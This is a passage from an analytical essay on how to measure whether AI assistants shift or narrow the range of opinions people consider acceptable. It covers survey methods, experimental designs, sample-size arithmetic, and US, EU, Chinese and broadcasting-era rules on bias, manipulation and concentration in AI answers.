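If fewer positions scored above zero a year later, the range would have narrowed. A cut-off at zero would give the Overton window the measurable edges it has lacked, but the choice of zero is arbitrary. A position that half the public finds very appropriate and half very inappropriate would also score exactly zero. Changing whom participants try to match can reveal such divisions. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) had people match either someone from their university or someone born in the same country as them. The farmer could try to match other farmers in one round and city residents in the next.

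The method is robust in some respects. König-Kersting (2025), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, repeated the money-sharing task with 1,228 Americans. In the first of two experiments, only 52% could later recall whether the task had asked for their own view or most people's. Yet ratings were much the same whether or not participants had understood this, and whether or not they were paid for matching others' answers. But König-Kersting notes that personal views and social norms largely agree about sharing money. The payment should matter most where they differ, as in pluralistic ignorance, which his results don't cover. Online participants might also ask a chatbot which answer most people would give, and the game would then measure the chatbot's estimate of the norm.

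### Private answers and public ones

A list experiment protects people by hiding which statements they agree with. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, describe one from Kenya. Interviewers read out four things that might have happened during an election campaign, such as meeting a politician, and asked how many had happened to the respondent, but not which. Another group, chosen at random, heard the same list with a fifth item about receiving money from a party or politician. The estimate is

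share who received money = average count for five items − average count for four items.

If the averages were 2.0 and 1.8, for example, the estimate would be 20%. Researchers can compare this estimate with answers to a direct question to find out how many people hide their views. The gap is an indirect sign of social pressure, but it can disappear when groups face opposite pressures. If Democrats hide a belief that Republicans feel obliged to profess, the two errors may cancel out in the national figure.

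This protection makes the estimates much less precise. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment needs about 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list gives the more accurate estimate in a survey of 1,000 people only if the direct answers are biased by more than 5.6 points, or 3.9 points in a survey of 2,000. That bias is usually below 10 points, and on some subjects it is about zero. Lists are even worse at comparing groups. With 2,000 people, the true difference between users and non-users would have to exceed 20 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

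Some published gaps between public and private opinion are much larger than the usual 10 points. The *Social Pressure Index* (2024), from the American think tank Populace, used list experiments in a survey with more than 19,000 responses. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, highlights the index's finding that 26% of Americans publicly agreed that the government should restrict views deemed discriminatory or offensive, but only 5% agreed privately. The survey covered more than 60 topics, and because the comparisons are imprecise, the most striking one probably exaggerates the true gap.

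Researchers can also vary whether other people will see an answer, as Bursztyn and colleagues did with donations in Pittsburgh. Bocconi University's *Political Opinions Under Pressure* describes research by Luca Braghieri in which concern about social image made public statements up to 50% less informative. This method records what people do under pressure, but the result depends on the audience the researchers choose. Students may hide different opinions from other students than from their parents.

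A simpler method is to ask people whether they would voice their opinions. Axios' *America's secret opinions* (2024) reports that 61% of Americans in the Populace survey said they keep their true opinions on sensitive topics to themselves. But people also keep quiet because they are shy or bored, and the figure doesn't identify which opinions people consider unsafe to voice. A useful question would name an opinion and a setting, and ask those who would stay silent why.

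The direct rating comes closest to the everyday meaning of a reasonable opinion. However, it records the respondent's own standard, and the farmer may think the tax reasonable while expecting her neighbours to shun anyone who supports it. People may also call a position reasonable to seem open-minded. Asking the farmer how many of her neighbours would call the position reasonable would measure a norm instead, though her answer would have the same weaknesses as any other estimate. The coordination game is probably the best main measure, with questions about people's own opinions and their estimates of support to help interpret it.

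### Linking a change to assistants

A good measure can establish that opinion has changed, but not why. Researchers also need to know what would have happened without assistants.

Researchers could randomly assign some volunteers to use an assistant for several weeks and others to go without. The main rival explanation for any difference between the groups would be what the second group did instead, such as watching more television, which may have changed them. Giving everyone an assistant but varying the version avoids this problem, though it measures only the difference between the versions. It may also be more practical, because many people already use AI daily. *Tailored to you* cites surveys in which around a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults reported doing so.

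Experiments that randomise individuals can miss effects on people who don't use assistants. If users repeat what they have read to their neighbours, the control group changes too, and the comparison understates the effect. Researchers could instead assign different versions of an assistant to whole towns and survey everybody. If non-users' opinions then differed between towns with different versions, that would be evidence that the effect had spread. The main rival explanation is local events, such as a factory closure that turns one town against a policy. These should balance out if the study covers hundreds of towns, but not if it covers only six.

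Outages and bans are natural experiments that can cover whole countries. An outage removes an assistant from millions of people for reasons unrelated to their politics, but it usually lasts only hours, users can switch to a competitor, and other news that day may explain any change in opinion. Bans last longer, as when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. The main alternative explanation for a change in opinion during a ban is the politics behind it, since a government that blocks an assistant may also be restricting newspapers or campaigning against foreign technology.

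When a company launches an assistant in some countries before others, researchers can calculate

effect = change in early countries − change in late countries.

If the acceptability of a view rises by 4 points in countries where an assistant launched early and by 3 points where it launched late, the estimated effect of the assistant is 1 point. This assumes that opinion would otherwise have changed equally in both groups. It might not have, because companies may launch first in richer countries or those with looser rules, where opinion may already be moving differently. Surveys from several years before the launch would help to check whether the groups were already changing at different rates.

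A sudden change to a model's instructions allows a sharper comparison of users' opinions before and after. xAI's changes to Grok in 2025 altered its answers within hours, while most other things in its users' lives stayed the same. The main alternative explanation for any shift in users' opinions is publicity, because many people who had never used Grok read about its remarks in the news. A change that drew less attention would be a better test, provided the company published the old and new instructions with their dates.

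### A five-day trial and its control group

*Tailored to you*, the trial of personalised chatbots by researchers at Google DeepMind, is useful for its long exposure and its control group. The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, another had one with a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and the control group had one that started afresh each day.

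Across all three groups, participants' ratings of how acceptable it is to use AI rose over the five days by 0.17 points for seeking advice, 0.45 for seeking emotional support, 0.47 for friendship and 0.74 for sharing intimate information.

The groups' final ratings of friendship and intimate sharing did not differ significantly, so the control group had drifted about as far as the others. Without that group, readers could easily have credited personalisation with these changes. On advice, after adjustment for first ratings, the control group ended up 0.22 points above the group whose chatbot had a memory and 0.15 above the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire. Personalisation may therefore have slightly held back the rise in approval.

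Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the drift could have come from using one, from answering the same questions twice, or from spending a week thinking about personal relationships. The paper attributes several of its results to repeated exposure. This is plausible, but for the ratings of acceptability, only a group that used no AI could confirm it. The trial was also too small to detect subtle differences between groups. The researchers planned for about 380 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, or 9 points on a 100-point scale if answers have a standard deviation of 30.

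### Why small effects are easy to miss

The number of people a simple experiment needs in each group is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *d*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers and *d* is the effect to be detected. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that if there were no effect, the study would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real effect of size *d* four times out of five. With a standard deviation of 30,

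- a 3-point effect requires 2 × 7.84 × 900 / 9, or about 1,570 people per group
- a 1-point effect requires 2 × 7.84 × 900 / 1, or about 14,100 people per group.

An experiment with 500 people per group would miss a real 1-point effect about 92% of the time. A difference between groups of that size has to reach about 3.7 points to be statistically significant, so if the experiment did detect the effect, the published estimate would be nearly four times its true size or more. Ordinary polls would also struggle to detect a 1-point change, because the margin of error on the difference between two polls of 1,000 people is about 2.6 points on the same scale.

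A one-point shift in opinion can matter in a large country. Suppose 50 million adults rate the acceptability of an opinion from 0 to 100, their ratings form a bell curve centred on 50, and anything above 50 counts as acceptable. If every rating rose by one point, few people would notice a change in themselves, but about 665,000 adults (1.3%) would start to rate the opinion as acceptable.

Researchers can reduce the numbers by questioning people before the experiment as well as after it. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the required sample falls by a factor of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, to about 5,100 per group for a 1-point effect. Randomising whole towns has the opposite effect, because people in the same town resemble each other and each extra resident adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of

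1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of people surveyed in each town and *ρ* is how closely their answers resemble each other. With 100 people per town and a *ρ* of just 0.02, the study needs almost three times as many participants.

### Asking a model what the public thinks

Language models could also be used to estimate perceived opinion. The four that Powdthavee and Geiger tested could estimate perceived support for climate action from a country's name alone. When also given the share of people who were actually willing to pay, Claude and Llama were off by an average of only 5.35 points. GPT and Gemini became less accurate, with errors of around 14 and 15 points, because they relied too heavily on that figure.

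The models didn't seem to be recalling survey results, since attaching the wrong country's name to a set of facts hardly worsened their estimates. False figures for willingness to pay worsened them more, at least for three of the four models. The better models apparently applied a general rule that people think others are somewhat less willing than they are. An ordinary statistical regression using the same kind of data was about as accurate as Claude.

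An average error of five points is impressive for a map of the world, but it is too large for detecting a shift of one to three points. A model's answers also can't reflect changes in opinion since its training unless someone supplies new data, so the same model might answer a question the same way a year later whether or not the public had changed. Powdthavee and Geiger more modestly propose using models to find places where misperceptions are probably large, so that researchers can concentrate their surveys there.

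*Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that replacing human answers with generated ones risks "a form of epistemic collapse", in which opinion research loses its connection to the people it is meant to represent. The danger is greatest in research on the influence of AI itself. If a model underestimated farmers' support for a methane tax and a newspaper printed its figure as a poll, farmers who supported the tax might keep quiet. A real survey of what farmers say in public would then seem to confirm the model's estimate.

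### One study of the whole chain

A single study in 200 towns could test most of the argument about assistants. Researchers would first audit the leading assistants' default answers, using ordinary writing requests or the essays that Azzopardi and Moshfeghi used to reduce refusals. They would then choose 20 issues on which the assistants take similar positions and tend to leave out or play down a view that many people hold. Failure to find 20 would cast doubt on the premise that assistants rank opinions in similar ways.

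An AI company would then offer residents of all 200 towns a free subscription for a year. For each town, a lottery would pick ten of twenty issues on which the assistant would give its normal answers. On the other ten, it would present every widely held position, with recent poll figures. Each issue would get normal answers in 100 towns and the full set of positions in the other 100. A factory closure might change a town's politics, but it would be unlikely to affect only the ten issues the lottery had picked.

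Researchers would survey 100 people in each town, including non-users, before the trial, after six months and at the end. Participants would give their own opinions, estimate local support and play the coordination game. Researchers would also invite everyone to publish a short signed statement in the local newspaper, which tests willingness to speak better than a hypothetical question does.

If the normal answers narrow the range of acceptable opinion, fewer positions should score above zero in the game on the issues that received those answers. If people's own opinions changed but the scores didn't, assistants would be persuading users without changing what those users think others accept. Shifts to the left on some issues and to the right on others would be evidence against an overall political drift, though the range of acceptable opinion could still narrow. To test for feedback, the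 researchers could give each town's published statements to fresh copies of the model and ask how common each view was. This would imitate an assistant that searches the web, but not the slower process of training a new model on what people have written.

With 20,000 participants and a *ρ* of 0.02, the study could detect an average difference of about 2 points on a single issue. If only three in ten residents used the assistant and it had no effect on the rest, users' answers would have to shift by an average of almost 7 points to produce that difference. Combining the 20 issues and adjusting for earlier answers would allow the study to detect smaller effects. The company would have to cooperate for a year and let outsiders publish whatever they found. Non-users couldn't opt out of living beside people who had the assistant, so the company would have to be able to justify releasing either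 version to everyone.

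## What governments and regulators have done and could do

Few AI companies would volunteer for the 200-town study, since outsiders would publish the results whatever they were. A government could order them to take part, but governments have mostly made rules about AI answers without waiting for evidence of how those answers affect the public. Some rules concern slant, and others concern range, meaning which positions an assistant will present or defend. A few affect concentration, meaning the reliance of many people on a small number of assistants. Any slant or omission matters more when concentration is high.

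| Measure | Who must comply | What it mainly addresses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on "woke AI" and budget office guidance | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Intentional slant | In force; the guidance expires in December 2027 unless renewed |
| US consumer agency's proposed statement on accuracy | Companies that offer AI to American consumers | Hidden, intentional slant | Proposed in July 2026 |
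| EU ban on manipulative AI | Companies that supply or use such systems | Harmful manipulation, whatever its politics | In force since February 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models, if they sign | Large-scale manipulation | Commission can enforce the underlying law since August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Designated platforms and search engines | Potentially slant, range and concentration | In force |
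| China's rules on generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Range | In force since August 2023 |

### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

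The ban on intentionally encoding ideological judgements leaves out a lot of slant. For example, it doesn't cover a model that leans left because of the text it learned from, if nobody at the company intended that. A company can also be open about its ideological judgements by disclosing the model's hidden instructions, specifications or test results. Slant is therefore a clearer violation when the company keeps it secret.

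The order doesn't define neutrality, and its examples are all of left-leaning bias. They include critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism, as well as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Officials therefore have no example to help them judge whether a model leans too far right.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned Trump's order into purchasing rules. At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a document summarizing the model, user guides and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts, the results of political bias tests, and details of any changes made to comply with regulations from governments other than the US federal government, which would include state governments. The budget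 office restated the neutrality principle without the order's reference to diversity, equity and inclusion, but it added no definition or passing score. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays for removing the model.

Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on applying the guidance. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, a revised draft made contractors responsible for ensuring that a model was "developed and monitored" under the two principles. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of it (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI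 clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued its policy on 1 October, before formal rulemaking. The policy was due to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

These rules cover only what the government buys. But a company may not want to maintain a separate model for officials, so a change made to keep a contract could reach the public too.

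### Hidden slant as consumer deception

Trump's second order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs", and the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States with laws that Commerce judged onerous could lose some federal broadband money. The order's main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado has since replaced. The revised law concerns decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and loans (Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026), so this part of the dispute has little to do with how an assistant presents opinions on abortion or a carbon tax.

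But the order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to explain how the law against deceptive business practices applies to AI models. The agency responded in July 2026 with a draft, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which argues that companies present their assistants as accurate and objective, so users reasonably expect no hidden agenda. A company that secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal may therefore be deceiving them. The FTC accepts that a company may avoid the problem by truthfully stating its model's aims.

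Moriarty, a lawyer who once advised the FTC's previous chair, points out that this theory covers a company's claims about its model, not the claims in the model's output. A company could sell an openly progressive or conservative assistant without deceiving anyone. But the FTC finds an implied promise of neutrality in the ordinary marketing of AI, so a company that has never mentioned politics might need a prominent disclaimer. Moriarty also notes that in an earlier case, the FTC refused to treat silence alone about a product as deception, because the concept would then have almost no limits.

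The FTC's examples are again one-sided, such as a developer that trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts. The FTC also believes that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses could break the law, according to *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026). The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, complained that the FTC did not identify which practices would count as violations beyond a few simple examples. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) was more sympathetic to the premise and argued that the integrity of systems people rely on for information is a consumer protection issue. The FTC took comments until 31 July and does not appear to have adopted a final version of the policy statement.

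In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots, when asked, ranked Trump the worst of recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might break state law on deceptive business practices. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, so it is hard to see which true answer the companies had suppressed.

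### The First Amendment

The US Constitution makes it difficult for any American government to regulate AI assistants' answers directly. In a joint comment, three digital rights groups (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026) compare the FTC's proposal to a rule for newspapers. Few people would call it consumer protection if an agency announced that newspapers promise to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a disclaimer.

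The groups argue that a company makes editorial choices when it trains and instructs a model, and that the model has no neutral original state for the FTC to restore. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that social media companies engage in protected expression when they select and arrange posts. The Court added that the government may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court had struck down a law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers, even though the law's defenders argued that a few owners controlled the press.

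An assistant's answer is less certain to count as the company's own speech, because nobody at the company chose its words. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. But users have a separate right to receive information, so a court could strike down a law requiring balanced answers even if the output itself were not protected speech.

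Rules on government purchasing and disclosure have better prospects in court. The digital rights groups concede that the government may generally choose what it buys, so the procurement order "may well be permissible". Courts also sometimes allow laws that make companies disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a product. The text of a system prompt might qualify, but a statement that the company has put ideology before accuracy probably wouldn't, because requiring it would force the company to take the government's side in an argument.

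### Manipulation and civic discourse in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates manipulation but sets no standard of political neutrality. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. National authorities judge cases and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

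A slanted answer about rent control would rarely meet this test. Even if it shifted readers' opinions by two or three points, a regulator would struggle to identify a manipulative technique, a specific decision it caused and a significant harm. The ban is much better suited to a chatbot that frightens users into buying something than to a summary that leaves out a respectable opinion.

The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories must assess four risks, which include harmful manipulation as well as dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Harmful manipulation here covers strategic attempts to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. Companies run their own evaluations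 and report to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Experiments in which researchers told models to persuade people measure something close to this risk. An unplanned lean in a model's ordinary answers differs from this risk because no one is pursuing a strategy.

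The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce any negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". Outside auditors check their work every year, and approved researchers can request data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its turnover.

An assistant built into a designated service falls under these duties through that service, as Grok does on X. Stand-alone chatbots are harder to classify. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold, and the Commission began to consider whether to designate it. The Act defines a search engine partly by its ability to search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT fits this definition when it searches the web, but much less clearly when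 it answers from what it learned in training, though a user would see little difference between the two.

The Act doesn't define civic discourse either. If assistants made it embarrassing to defend nuclear power, the Commission would have to decide whether this had harmed public debate or only changed it.

### A range set by the state

China's government openly decides which opinions an assistant may express. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". Their services must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

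An accompanying technical standard requires providers to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of another set that includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. To comply, a model therefore has to give acceptable answers on these subjects rather than avoid politics altogether.

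The measures narrow the range and impose a slant, and they do nothing about concentration, since every large provider has to meet the same standard. Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refuse more political questions than foreign ones, which is consistent with this. The general rule is public, so users know that limits exist. But they can't see which questions a company has tested its model on, and a user who gets a bland answer about a protest may not know what is missing.

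### What broadcasting rules can teach

Democracies have regulated political balance before. From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required American radio and television stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, acted mainly on complaints. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969 because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. The FCC stopped enforcing it in 1987, partly because it believed stations were avoiding controversy to prevent complaints.

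In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tested whether the doctrine had discouraged stations from covering public issues. They found that news, talk and public affairs formats grew from about 7% of AM radio stations in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. If the doctrine had been encouraging such coverage, these formats should have declined after its repeal. However, music was moving to FM at the time, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast, and satellites had made it cheap to distribute a national talk show. The figures are therefore good evidence that stations didn't need the doctrine to talk about politics, but weaker evidence that it had kept them from doing so. They also don't measure how many different opinions listeners heard, since many of the new stations could have carried the same host.

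Britain still has such a rule. Broadcasters licensed by the regulator Ofcom must treat political controversies with "due impartiality", where "due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme. They don't have to give every view equal time. On major controversies, they must include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give each due weight, but can spread them across a series of linked programmes. Ofcom also requires news to be accurate. In 2018, it ruled against the BBC because a radio presenter had not sufficiently challenged false claims about climate change by Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor.

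Due weight would be a reasonable aim for an assistant. It resembles OpenAI's own rule on presenting several perspectives and would avoid the false balance that Koehler studied. Balance over a series applies to assistants only in part. An assistant that argues for a carbon tax in one answer and against it in the next may be balanced on average, but a user who asks once sees only one side. A fair standard would therefore have to apply to each answer presented as an overview, while leaving users free to ask for a one-sided speech.

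Enforcement would have to be very different. Everyone hears the same broadcast, so a listener can complain and Ofcom can play the recording. A user sees only her own answer and may not know what it leaves out. A regulator would have to judge a distribution of answers by asking the same question many times. To estimate what share of answers gives only one side, it would need approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

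answers, where *p* is the true share and *e* is the margin of error. In the worst case, when *p* is 0.5, a margin of 3 percentage points requires about 1,070 answers. A hundred questions would take 107,000, which a computer can collect cheaply. But these would be answers to a stranger with no history. They would miss what the assistant tells a user whose politics it has inferred from months of conversation.

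AI assistants have no close equivalent to the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, because anyone with enough computing power can offer another model. But the temptation to avoid trouble applies to AI companies too. A company that faced a fine for every biased answer could make its assistant refuse political questions, which would reduce measurable bias but deprive users of arguments they had asked for.

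### The power to define neutral

Any regulator that can impose penalties for bias in AI assistants has to decide what an unbiased answer would contain. It could make an opinion look respectable by treating its omission as bias, or disreputable by treating its inclusion as distortion. The regulator would then have the influence over which opinions seem acceptable that people fear assistants might have.

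The Fairness Doctrine is a precedent for the partisan use of a neutral rule. In a 1976 book, the former television executive Fred Friendly described how people connected with the Democratic Party used complaints under the doctrine to put pressure on conservative radio stations in the 1960s. An organised party could use the rule to make an opponent's broadcasts expensive. The digital rights groups expect the FTC's proposal to outlast its current leadership, and warn that a later commission could use the same theory against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccines. Similarly, EPIC, a privacy organisation, and its partners objected that GSA's draft clause didn't define neutrality and would let the government judge it with its own benchmarks. They said the government could then press companies to follow the politics of whichever administration was in office.

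Without regulation, companies decide which questions their assistants treat as open, and xAI showed how quickly one company can change that decision. Companies aren't accountable to voters, and their users may not notice a change. This is the usual argument for regulation, but it doesn't follow that a government should have the same power. A user who dislikes Grok can switch to Claude, whereas a national standard would apply to both. Under regulation, companies would still write the answers, but they would also have a reason to please officials.

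Some measures don't require officials to define neutrality. For example, a regulator doesn't need a view on immigration to check whether a company has published the real instructions it gives its AI assistant. The proposals below differ mostly in how much they require someone to judge what is neutral, and in who would make that judgement.

### Audits, published instructions and usage data

An independent audit could report an assistant's default lean, how many positions its answers include and what it refuses to argue. The auditor's choice of questions can considerably affect the results. In the replication of The Washington Post's test, for example, removing fringe questions made GPT-5.5 look much less slanted. A government that appointed a single auditor would therefore be choosing that auditor's definition of bias.

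Regulators could limit the influence of any one auditor's politics by using several auditors, including ones with opposing politics, and requiring them to publish their questions and the answers they collected. The results should inform users, not determine fines. Some questions can also be checked against a standard that doesn't depend on the auditor's politics. For example, the Dutch data protection authority gave chatbots invented voters whose views matched a particular party, so it could check the advice without deciding which party was best. The digital rights groups think current benchmarks are too unreliable for the law to require companies to publish their scores. That seems right for political bias, because the results depend so much on the method.

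Publishing system prompts, with a dated log of every change, requires less judgement because the text already exists and a regulator only has to check that it is complete. The digital rights groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. Such a log probably wouldn't protect users directly, since few would read it and general warnings about bias did little to protect people from a slanted writing assistant. It would mainly help journalists and researchers, who could compare answers and opinions before and after a change. A log of prompts would miss any slant that comes from training, so companies should also log new model versions and changes to their written rules.

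If companies publish the instructions they give their AI assistants, officials could find lines they dislike and quietly demand their removal. But the removal would appear in the log of changes, and a law could require companies to record government requests beside the changes that followed. Officials could make the same demands if the instructions were secret, with less risk of exposure.

Researchers also need to know what people ask. Without usage data, auditors can't tell a slanted answer that ten million people read from one that only the auditor saw. One model is the Digital Services Act, under which national regulators approve researchers who want data from very large platforms. But conversations with an assistant are more sensitive than most public posts. They may include medical worries or religious doubts, and a government that could read them would learn who held unpopular opinions.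 This danger is different from control over the answers, and perhaps worse. Companies could reduce it by releasing only counts, such as how many users asked about euthanasia and how often the answer gave only one side. Independent researchers could check the counting on a secure system.

These measures would make an assistant's slant and the range of opinions it presents easier to see, and they would supply missing evidence about exposure. They would not by themselves reduce the slant or widen the range.

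### More assistants to choose from

Governments could also try to reduce the influence of any one answer. They could require companies to let users choose a viewpoint, or to let other organisations supply instructions for the same model. A trade union, a church and a libertarian think tank could then each offer a version. This would widen the range of viewpoints available but do little to reduce the influence of the default, which many users would never change. It might also lead people to choose assistants that agree with them.

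Whoever writes a menu of viewpoints for an AI assistant still decides which opinions it includes. If a regulator required buttons marked "left", "centre" and "right", it would have to decide what belonged under each, and someone who wanted high taxes and little immigration might find no button that matched their views. Letting outside groups create the options avoids most of this problem, provided the company can't reject a group merely for its opinions. The company would still need some limit, for example on incitement to violence, and disputes over that limit would resemble today's disputes over content on social media.

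A public-service assistant would offer an alternative without telling private companies what to say. Switzerland took a step in this direction in September 2025, when two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with public weights and documented training data. Apertus is a model for others to build on rather than a national adviser, but a public broadcaster could use something like it to answer questions under an impartiality rule.

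The objection about power is strongest for a public assistant, because the state would be paying for the answers. Supporters can point out that some public broadcasters have independent boards and that nobody would have to use the assistant. But formal independence can be fragile. In July 2025, the US Congress withdrew about $1.1 billion from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, after Trump accused public radio and television of bias. A public assistant would need funding that a government could not easily cut over an unwelcome answer, and it should be one source among many.

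Competition policy deals most directly with concentration in the industry. Authorities can block mergers, stop a phone maker from favouring its own assistant, or make it easier for users to take their saved conversations to a rival. The digital rights groups recommend competition enforcement as the lawful response to concentration. Enforcement doesn't normally require anyone to judge assistants' answers, although officials can attach political conditions to a merger. In June 2025, the FTC allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on condition that Omnicom did not steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics. Clear limits on such conditions and court review would reduce this risk.

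More competitors would limit the damage from one company's mistake or one owner's preferences, but they might not produce more varied answers. Röttger and colleagues found that models from rival developers already take very similar positions on most issues. If this is because developers use similar training text and have similar ideas of a good answer, ten companies with equal market shares could still give the public much the same impression of which opinions are reasonable.
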